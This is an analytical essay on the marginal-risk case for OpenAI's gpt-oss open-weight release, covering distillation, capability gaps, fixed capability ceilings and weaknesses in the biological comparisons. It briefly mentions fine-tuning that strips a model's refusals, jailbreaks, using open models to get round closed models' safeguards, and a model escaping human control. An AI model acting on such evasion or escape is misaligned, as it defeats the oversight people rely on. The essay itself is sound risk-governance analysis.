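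They do it mainly by distillation, which means prompting one model and training another on its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions, but they object when rivals do it without permission, often through false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The people behind the accounts either train on the answers directly or use the model to produce practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

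In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, including the developers of all three of OpenAI's baselines. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models.

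The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but according to Epoch AI's data, these came out in August and late September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it cannot have used them during that period. The specific campaign the agencies describe for Alibaba dates from late 2025, after the Qwen model that OpenAI tested. The skills they list include coding, mathematics, legal work and writing, but not biology.

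OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30, 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company describes an operation to extract its models' private reasoning, the intermediate steps that it keeps from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI names only one company, Moonshot. It says that people working on Moonshot's behalf were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it does not know whether the rest was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution, citing security.

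Other American companies report larger campaigns. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions with Claude over six weeks, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

It is much harder to say how much the Chinese models gained from all this. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges with DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax. One outside estimate puts those exchanges at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune R1. CNAS reasons that well-run companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble if it were not worthwhile.

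That is a fair inference, but CNAS admits that nobody can measure the gain from distillation. A direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles. Distillation might explain this pattern, but companies short of computing power might also produce it by concentrating on skills that sell.

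Nearly all the American models that the agencies list as copied by Chinese companies are closed. This matters for the decision about gpt-oss because Moonshot could still have bought access to GPT-4o and trained on its answers if OpenAI had never published gpt-oss. Western developers therefore influence Chinese capability mostly by selling access to closed models, which they would have done whether or not they published any weights.

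The one exception on the agencies' lists is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, which they include among those that Moonshot distilled. An open model is convenient to distill because nobody can ban the user and its reasoning is visible. The agencies do not say how much Moonshot used it or what it gained. Kimi K2 came out before gpt-oss, but if Moonshot used gpt-oss-20b to build a later model, OpenAI's release contributed a little to the Chinese baseline for the next release.

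Chinese developers have also built directly on Western weights. DeepSeek made some of its small R1 models by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and Wallace and colleagues cite an "uncensored" copy of one of them. But Western developers now build on Chinese weights much more often than the reverse. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops*, a study by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

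### The reply that China would get there anyway

The commission's study also gives evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is borrowed. It finds that Chinese laboratories have worked close to the frontier despite their limited computing power, and have developed architectural and training methods that are now standard across the industry. Companies that only copied other developers would not have produced methods that those developers now use.

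Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120b, 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen 3 Thinking and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek R1-0528. The Chinese developers used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI did on its open model, so their results need no special explanation. These estimates do not rule out the possibility that distilled data made their training more efficient.

OpenAI's own history is also a rough test. It published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025. All three Chinese baselines appeared in that gap, so holding back its weights did not prevent them. The test is imperfect because Meta kept publishing Llama throughout the later part of that period and OpenAI kept selling access to its closed models.

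The House chairmen instead say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The two positions are partly compatible. Chinese developers can be inventive and still save time by copying, and if American companies stopped distillation, Chinese models might only be delayed. So the premise of the counterfactual argument looks sound for a single decision about open weights. It is weaker as a claim about Western developers as a group, because they have probably helped raise the baseline they now compare themselves with.

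### How much time withholding a model buys

If an equally capable Chinese open-weight model will eventually be released, withholding a Western one only delays attackers. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated the gap at around three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, it found an average gap of four months, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. The gap is wider in some skills. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

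How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, finds a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. In OpenAI's biology tests, the Chinese models likewise fell furthest behind gpt-oss on protocols that were not online.

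In general ability, OpenAI's gpt-oss at best matched the leading open models already available, so its release gave attackers that level of ability little or no earlier. Epoch AI's index scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141, R1-0528 at about 142 and Qwen 3 Thinking at about 146, with overlapping margins of error. A company that published the weights of its best closed model would give attackers that model's capability several months early. It could not use the counterfactual argument to justify the release until an open model caught up.

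None of these figures measures biological capability, where the gap could be longer or shorter. A few months' delay is worth more if governments and companies use the time, for example to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Whether Beijing will keep the supply open

The argument also depends on China continuing to let its companies publish weights. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into this phrase, because Xi's next point was about security and control, and the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

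For now, open release serves Beijing well. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world and undercuts the high prices of American companies. It also suits developers who lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. The government could stop these releases, so Webster infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published in 2026. Webster thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

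Officials appear to be reconsidering. That same July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with leading Chinese AI companies about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, says the discussions covered both open and closed models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as participants and adds that some of the models had not yet been released. The Financial Times reported possible export controls on model weights, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, but Reuters could not verify that report.

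The motive reported in those accounts is mainly to protect valuable technology, but safety could become another. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, says in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that China may come to find the most capable models too dangerous to release openly because of cyber and biological risks. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, notes that state support has helped Chinese open models a great deal and may not last.

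By late November 2026, though, the House chairmen still described restrictions as something Beijing had reportedly considered. Z.ai, one of the companies in the July talks, had the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity rankings that October. The chairmen do see commercial terms tightening, as new licenses require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements. That could raise costs for a company like Airbnb, but it would not stop a criminal who ignores the license.

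If Beijing did stop open releases, the existing models would remain available, but the baseline would stop rising. A Western developer could use the last Chinese models to justify releasing a model of equal capability, but not a stronger one. Demand for Western open models would meanwhile grow. Hsu regards a Chinese retreat as an opening for the United States and wants it to publish new and better models on a regular schedule. A company that took this advice would soon be publishing models with no Chinese equivalent and would need another argument that they were safe to release.

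## The case for a fixed limit on capability

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published the main objection to their own comparison in the limitations section of the gpt-oss paper. They warn that a series of open-weight releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single release being a clear jump. (Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's rules.) They add that if AI keeps improving at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High. OpenAI had reasoned similarly a few weeks earlier, when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

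Wallace and colleagues ask only that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Supporters of a fixed limit go further and would block the release of any model above a certain capability, even if an equally capable model was already available.

Others had made the argument before gpt-oss came out. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* warned that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk indefinitely" could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, and compared this to a frog in slowly heated water. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats in its chapter on open weights that the total risk can grow substantially even if each release looks acceptable.

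The fullest statement of this case is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure and object only to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They write mainly about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Publishing weights is a more drastic version of that decision, because the developer gives up most of its safeguards at once.

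### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 50 out of 100 on a biology test. Developers agree that a new model may beat the best available one by up to 3 points, because a gain that small hardly helps an attacker. The first release scores 53 and becomes the new baseline. The second scores 56, and by the tenth the score is 80. Every developer has kept to the rule and can truthfully say that its own model added only 3 points.

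Suppose the developers agree on a fixed limit of 70 instead. The first six releases still pass, the last of them at 68. The seventh would score 71, so its developer has to hold it back or make it weaker.

More generally, if the best model starts at *b* and each release may add *t* points, the score after *n* releases can reach *b* + *nt*, limited only by the top of the scale. A fixed limit *L* allows only (*L* − *b*)/*t* increases of *t* points, rounded down. In the example, that is 20/3, or six after rounding.

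*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could make risk grow exponentially. Risk would grow only linearly if releases came at a steady pace and each added a constant 3 points. It would grow exponentially if each release could add a percentage of the baseline. From a baseline of 50, a 6% allowance also adds 3 points at first, but it brings the tenth release to about 90. More frequent releases would also speed up the rise, and the paper predicts that the number of models will keep growing.

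A model's danger may not rise in proportion to its score. Suppose beginners get stuck at one stage of the work, and a model has to score 70 to get them past it. If each release adds 3 points and the seventh is the first to reach 70, the first six do little harm and the seventh does a great deal. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one has no reason to treat the seventh differently.

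According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organizations in established risk management use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. AI developers increasingly measure risk relative to a baseline instead, and they don't all use the same one. If the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can rise across the industry without anyone noticing.

### What makes the baseline move

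None of this happens if developers apply the comparison strictly. If the best available model scores 50 and no release may exceed the best available model, the tenth release will still score 50 or less. European transport regulation has a rule of this kind, which Williams and colleagues describe as requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a rule prevents the release of a model more dangerous than any already available, though the number of models at that level can still grow.

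A ratchet therefore needs something else to push the baseline up. The simplest possibility is a tolerance, like the 3 points in the example. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss when it accepted that the release might add a little biological capability, as long as it did not "significantly" advance what open models could do. OpenAI did not say how many points would be significant.

The phrase "on most tests" can also include an unstated tolerance. Suppose all the open models score the same on five tests. A new model then scores ten points higher on one test and the same on the other four, so its developer reports that existing models equal it on most tests. Four more developers do the same, each with a gain on a different remaining test. An attacker who picks the best model for each task now has models that score ten points higher on all five.

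Measurement error can also raise the baseline, even when the rule allows no tolerance. Some of the confidence intervals in OpenAI's tests are several points wide. Suppose the best available model has a true score of 50, and two developers each have a model with a true score of 53. One developer's test gives 50 and the other's gives 56. The first developer publishes its model and the second doesn't, so the best available model now has a true score of 53. The errors don't cancel out, because models that score too low by chance are published and models that score too high are withheld. With a fixed limit of 70, a model with a true score of 73 might also be published because of measurement error, but the next developer would still have to stay under 70.

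The baseline also rises if someone outside the agreement keeps advancing. When an outsider publishes a model that scores 60, developers who follow the strict rule may release models that score up to 60 too. The outsider causes the rise in capability, and the others only add more models at the new level, unless the outsider learns from their releases. Chinese developers do learn from Western models, though mostly from closed ones. This arithmetic doesn't show whether accepted capability has risen since gpt-oss. That requires checking the record of later releases.

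A comparison with a fixed baseline avoids this problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A pre-AI baseline works as a fixed limit even though it measures marginal risk. OpenAI used both kinds for gpt-oss. Its High threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, while its comparison with DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi uses a baseline that rises with every stronger release. Alaga and Chen want developers to state which kind they are using and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

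### Whether a second equal model adds risk

A strict rule keeps the best score where it is, but risk could still rise if several equally capable models are more dangerous than one. Accidents are the clearest example. More people will follow bad medical advice from two popular chatbots than from one. Williams and colleagues point out that if a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model like it could double the chance. The added risk is less clear for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist with one good model may gain nothing from another just like it.

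For that to be true, attackers have to know that the existing model can help them. Williams and colleagues think some might not know this and might use a better-known model instead. Attackers also have to be able to switch models, which is probably easy in most cases but harder when moving from a closed model to an open one. Finally, the two models have to be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because different models tend to have different strengths.

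Brand matters most for the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. Anyone who can fine-tune a large model can find the strongest one on a public ranking, but a beginner may know only the company behind ChatGPT. The beginner still needs someone else to remove the model's refusals, and people have published uncensored versions of Chinese models too. So brand probably has a real but small effect.

Redundancy also makes a dangerous model harder to suppress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can significantly hinder casual misusers by taking a model down. If five companies have published equally dangerous models, the sites have to remove all five. The report adds that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If gpt-oss resembles OpenAI's closed models more than Qwen does, an attacker could learn more from it about getting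 round ChatGPT's safeguards, and a comparison of biology scores would not show this.

How much these effects matter is an open question. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even the broader question of how much counterfactual risk open models pose compared with closed ones remains unclear.

A moral objection also applies, even if the second model changes nothing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have become ill even if that mine had protected them. Some courts would still hold every operator liable.

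*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other unsafe laboratories would not excuse it. The post also argues that with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter objected with the case of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing one developer only lowers it to 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore about 3 percentage points, and it would look even smaller if the other developers were more dangerous.

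That calculation fits accidents better than biological misuse, where a second model with the same capability doesn't add an independent chance of disaster. Biosecurity also offers some support for the other side. Williams and colleagues note that people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low when several already work with a virus. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated.

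### Who sets the standard

An attacker will use the most dangerous model available, so a developer has to compare its own model with that one. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues worry that a single company could set off a rapid race to the bottom this way. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax the company's safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) already marks down a company's rules for letting the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

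DeepSeek published R1-0528 in the same month that Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 as a biological precaution. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that R1-0528 went on to beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks do not measure biological danger, so the result does not show that R1-0528 was equally risky. But a company that relied on such scores could have cited DeepSeek's release as a reason to set aside the precaution Anthropic had taken. Özcan and colleagues want developers to base openness on demonstrated safety, and they explicitly reject precedent as a reason.

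The problem gets worse if companies count models that do not exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favors marginal risk for dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, but warns that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it assumes the others will. Two companies could then both publish a model at 80, though neither would have done so alone. OpenAI did not rely on expected models for gpt-oss, since all three Chinese models were already online. But the argument that withholding a model only delays attackers by a few months depends on expected releases, so the objection applies to it.

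### Objections to a fixed limit

A company that adopts a limit of 70 cannot stop another from publishing a model at 80. Once the other company does, attackers have the stronger model, and the careful company has only lost the benefits of its own release. Özcan and colleagues, who favor restricting the most capable open models, acknowledge that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Governments could impose a common limit, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that official bodies recognize restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards yet have no clear mechanism for acting on it.

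This objection is strongest against a company whose models trail the best open model. If a company already has the best open model, its next release would advance the frontier, so holding back delays that advance even if no other developer does the same. A limit shared by most leading developers would work better, since only the few outside it could raise the baseline.

Choosing the level also takes judgment, since test scores give no reason to set the limit at 70 rather than 60 or 80. Williams and colleagues consider absolute risk harder to measure than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating them. A capability limit avoids some of this difficulty because developers can test what a model does, but they still have to guess how much harm a given score implies. They may also raise the limit whenever one of their models reaches it, which would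 turn the fixed limit into another ratchet.

The Chinese developer Z.ai worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specializes in AI safety, on one of the most detailed attempts to set such limits. In that paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has yet spelled out thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that these should be lower than for closed models, whose developers can still step in after release. A model might therefore be acceptable on a company's servers but too capable to release for download.

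They would set the limit by weighing a model's dangerous abilities, who could exploit them and under what conditions, against society's capacity to cope. A capability that was once too dangerous could become acceptable with better screening of DNA orders, for example. This is reasonable, but it means the limit can move in either direction. Unlike under the ratchet, though, a competitor's release would not by itself justify raising the limit.

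A fixed limit can also forbid releases that add no danger. If a model that scores 80 is already widely downloaded, banning one that scores 75 does little to hinder attackers, and it denies researchers and businesses a model they might have good reason to prefer. Supporters of the limit can appeal to redundancy or the value of keeping a standard that others might adopt. Both matter, but they are harder to demonstrate than the benefits lost, especially once several models above the limit are available.

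### A ceiling with comparisons below it

The two approaches can be combined. A developer first asks whether the model crosses a fixed ceiling and, if so, does not publish the weights, whatever else is available. Below the ceiling, marginal risk helps decide how much caution the release needs. With a ceiling of 70 and a tolerance of 3 points, the rules give these results:

| Best available model | New model | Comparison only | Ceiling only | Combined |
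|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | Release | Release | Release |
| 50 | 65 | Withhold | Release | More testing and safeguards first |
| 68 | 71 | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| 80 | 75 | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

Tse and colleagues hold a version of this position. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome defined separately for biology and other fields. Developers could release models in a middle zone in stages or only to approved users. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing and monitoring a release needs. Models that surpass the best closed ones would need the most, and models well behind them much less. They also want developers to periodically review whether many small increases have changed where the threshold should be.

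Z.ai's involvement matters because the company publishes open-weight models, and a limit that only Western companies accepted would leave Chinese developers free to raise the baseline. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that Z.ai has some willingness to delay a release, but it doesn't yet show that the company would cancel one.

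The framework gives light treatment to models "well behind" the best closed models, but those keep improving, so a model that qualifies in 2027 may be more capable than the best closed model of 2026. Only the red lines prevent the gradual rise in permitted capability that the framework is meant to avoid, so they have to be specific enough to stop a release.

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* outlines the combined position. It supports assessing marginal risk, which keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger, but calls for a fixed standard to compare that risk with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes comparisons with other models as useful for assessing a release, but says an open-weight release should not depend on how the model compares with earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues come close to this position by telling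 developers to consider both kinds of risk, but they do not say which should take priority when the two conflict.

The conflict arises in the last row of the table, where another developer has already exceeded the ceiling. A developer who releases the model at 75 again relies on comparison alone, and one who withholds it may give up real benefits for a small reduction in risk. The combined position accepts that possible loss so that a competitor's release cannot raise the ceiling.

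## Whether the tests showed that gpt-oss added little

Supporters of the release and of a fixed limit both rely on OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to the biological capability of open models. The finding is fairly well supported for biological knowledge but less so for troubleshooting experiments, and OpenAI did not measure how much easier gpt-oss is to run than its Chinese rivals. Some flaws in the comparison exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, while others hide part of what it added.

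### Unequal elicitation

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to maximize its harmful capabilities, but tested the Chinese models largely unmodified. They concede that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. Since the Chinese models are the baseline, underestimating them makes gpt-oss's lead look bigger than it is. If gpt-oss came out only slightly ahead with this advantage, its lead would probably be no larger against Chinese models fine-tuned the same way, so the flaw strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

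The results for gpt-oss give a rough idea of how much the Chinese models might have gained. Most of its improvement came from losing its refusals and from browsing the web. Removing refusals would have helped the Chinese models mainly on Gryphon Free Response, the only one of the paper's four tests where refusals were common, and OpenAI had already used jailbreaks there. The lack of browsing probably held them back more, since it could have helped on more of the tests and OpenAI had found in earlier work that browsing substantially raises scores on biological tests.

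OpenAI tried to correct for this by using Perplexity's Deep Research tool as a stand-in for DeepSeek's model with web access. The tool may have run on an older model than R1-0528, and OpenAI didn't know whether Perplexity had trained the model further or only connected it to a search engine. Nobody had given the tool the practice at spotting protocol errors that gpt-oss received, and OpenAI had no equivalent for Qwen or Kimi. These limits mostly understate what an attacker could do with R1-0528, so the gap of 3 to 5 points that SecureBio's tests showed is more likely too large than too small. (Perplexity's engineers may also have made the model better at research than a lone attacker could, which would push the other way.)

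Wallace and colleagues explain that they could not fine-tune every model they compared. Fine-tuning just one Chinese model would still have shown whether it gained as much as gpt-oss did.

OpenAI's researchers also admit that they may not have got the most out of gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. This matters more for OpenAI's judgment that gpt-oss was below High capability, which depends on how capable the model can become, than for the comparison with Qwen. An attacker who found a better method could use it on Qwen too.

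Stronger Chinese models would also mean a higher absolute risk. If a fine-tuned Qwen would have beaten o3, gpt-oss added very little to the risk, but the public already had a more dangerous model than OpenAI's tests suggested.

### A different match on each test

OpenAI found that some open model came close to gpt-oss on most tests. It did not report that any one model came close on all of them. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues name Kimi K2 as the match for their fine-tuned model, while on ProtocolQA they name DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored slightly lower. An invented example shows how much a baseline assembled this way can hide:

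| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 46.7 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 | 46.7 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 60 | 46.7 |
| New model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

On each test, the new model matches an existing model, so its developer can truthfully report that it never beats the best available score. Yet its average is 13.3 points higher than any other model's, and it is the only model that does well on every test.

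An attacker could, however, download A, B and C and use each for what it does best. For each test, the attacker would already have a model that scores 60, so the new model would add nothing. If marginal risk means the improvement over the best available tool for each job, OpenAI was right to compare test by test, and comparing averages would exaggerate the danger.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the attacker switches between models. Suppose a project has three stages, one for each test, and a model's score is its chance of giving good advice at that stage. Someone who uses only model A has a 9.6% chance (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4) of getting good advice at all three stages. Someone who switches to the best model for each stage has a 21.6% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The new model gives the same 21.6% chance without switching, so it adds nothing for the second person but more than doubles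 the first person's chance. Real test scores are not probabilities of success, but the pattern would be similar in any project where failure at one stage makes the whole project fail.

A novice may not know which model to trust at which stage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments access to several leading models at once. They did this partly because a real attacker could check one model's answer against another's. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have. A single good all-round model might therefore help a novice more than OpenAI's test-by-test comparison implies.

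The example is deliberately extreme, though. All three Chinese models matched fine-tuned gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, the test closest to the danger, so nobody needed to switch models there. OpenAI also found that no open model consistently beat the others, so gpt-oss was not quite as strong across all the tests as it is in the table.

Another problem with the phrase "on most tests" is that it counts every test equally. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both measure whether a model can find the error in a faulty procedure. DeepSeek came close to gpt-oss on ProtocolQA, which uses public procedures, but no Chinese model did on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. If models can partly rely on memory for ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench is the better measure of the skill, and Chinese models matching gpt-oss on three tests out of four is less reassuring than it sounds. An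 attacker also couldn't have made up the difference by switching between Chinese models, because none was as good as gpt-oss on TroubleshootingBench.

Malicious fine-tuning does not explain gpt-oss's lead, because the model was already ahead without it. Web access might explain part of the lead, but the procedures were not available online.

All the models fell short of the expert baseline, so gpt-oss improved on a skill at which open models were still poor. OpenAI had singled out this skill as the furthest from expert level, and the improvement is the best evidence against the claim that gpt-oss added little.

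### Fine-tuned or released gpt-oss

The model card's introduction compares the Chinese models with fine-tuned gpt-oss, while Wallace and colleagues make their "at or near" claim about the released model without browsing. The choice of comparison affects what the result can show:

| Comparison | Which side has the advantage | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss against Chinese models as released | gpt-oss | A generous estimate of what the release adds |
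| Released gpt-oss without browsing against Chinese models as released | Roughly neither | How the models compare for ordinary users |
| Both sides fine-tuned and given web access | Neither | What the release adds for a capable attacker |

OpenAI did not run the comparison in the last row, which is the one needed to measure marginal risk. An attacker who can fine-tune gpt-oss can also fine-tune Qwen, and will use whichever fine-tuned model works better.

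Comparing the released models is fair to both sides but is little help in judging what attackers could do, because gpt-oss's safety training lowers its score. The released gpt-oss refused every question on Gryphon Free Response, so any Chinese model would at least match its score on that test. In OpenAI's other comparison, which avoids this problem, gpt-oss no longer refused and still scored about the same as the Chinese models.

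The fine-tuned model is therefore the best test of OpenAI's case, because the standard there is higher. The case meets that standard on the Gryphon and tacit knowledge tests, comes close on ProtocolQA and falls short on TroubleshootingBench.

### Measurement error

Wallace and colleagues describe gpt-oss as "within noise" of the Chinese models on Gryphon, meaning that the test did not detect a difference between them. The models may be equally good, or one may be better and the test too small to show it. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has only 52 questions, so each is worth almost two points. For a model that gets 30% of them right on a single attempt, the usual margin of error is about 12 points either way, if the questions are treated as a sample of all the problems a model might face. Repeated attempts reduce the error, and so does giving two models the same questions, so gpt-oss's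 lead on that test could still be statistically significant.

Picking the best of several models adds another error. Suppose three Chinese models all have a true score of 50, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the three measured scores will be about 53.4 on average. A new model with a true score of 53 will then seem to have a match among them, although it is 3 points better than all of them. Both effects make a match easier to find, which favors OpenAI's conclusion.

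A developer can guard against this by stating in advance how large a difference would matter, then showing that the true difference is probably smaller. OpenAI published no such margin for its comparison with other open models. METR raised a similar complaint about the High capability level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that a developer that will not publish its thresholds could at least show them to outside reviewers before testing begins.

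### The hardware an attacker needs

Two models with equal scores can differ a great deal in what it takes to run them. OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss's parameters to 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16. Applying the same compression to every parameter of the Chinese models gives a rough comparison:

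| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 62 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 235 billion | 125 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 671 billion | 356 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | About 530 GB | 7 |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs working memory. They may also make the Chinese models look better than they are, because compressing a finished model can make it less accurate, whereas OpenAI did the later stages of gpt-oss's training with the compression already in place.

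Fine-tuning gpt-oss is also cheaper than fine-tuning R1-0528, which has about seven times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b. The computing needed for each word of training depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so an attacker with a fixed budget can give gpt-oss much more training.

gpt-oss-120b offers roughly the ability of a much larger Chinese model on far less equipment. This matters to someone who has little money or wants to avoid leaving records with a cloud provider, but not much to the attacker in OpenAI's tests, who has a seven-figure budget and can afford seven processors. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the difference in equipment, so it understates the marginal risk.

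The smaller gpt-oss-20b is even easier to run but less capable. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5% without tools, against 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it gave wrong answers 91% of the time without web access, against 78% for the larger model. A novice would find it hard to spot those errors. People with home computers also already had alternatives. Wallace and colleagues cite uncensored copies of DeepSeek's small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which would fit in 16 gigabytes when compressed. Models of that size would be the right baseline for gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI compared only gpt-oss-120b with Chinese models.

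### From test scores to real harm

Even a perfect comparison of scores would show only that two models are equally good at the tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI developers' biological testing. They argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is hard to interpret because tests leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Multiple-choice questions cannot measure manual skill, for example, and most tests barely address how an attacker would get access to a suitable laboratory.

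By this reasoning, gpt-oss's failure to reach expert level on either protocol test is more informative than its good score on Gryphon. But Ho and Berg also have doubts about ProtocolQA, because its errors are artificial and an attacker could look up the correct version of a public protocol. They consider SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, since it tests tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues used that test for R1-0528 but not for Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2, the two models OpenAI relied on most for its claim that others had caught up.

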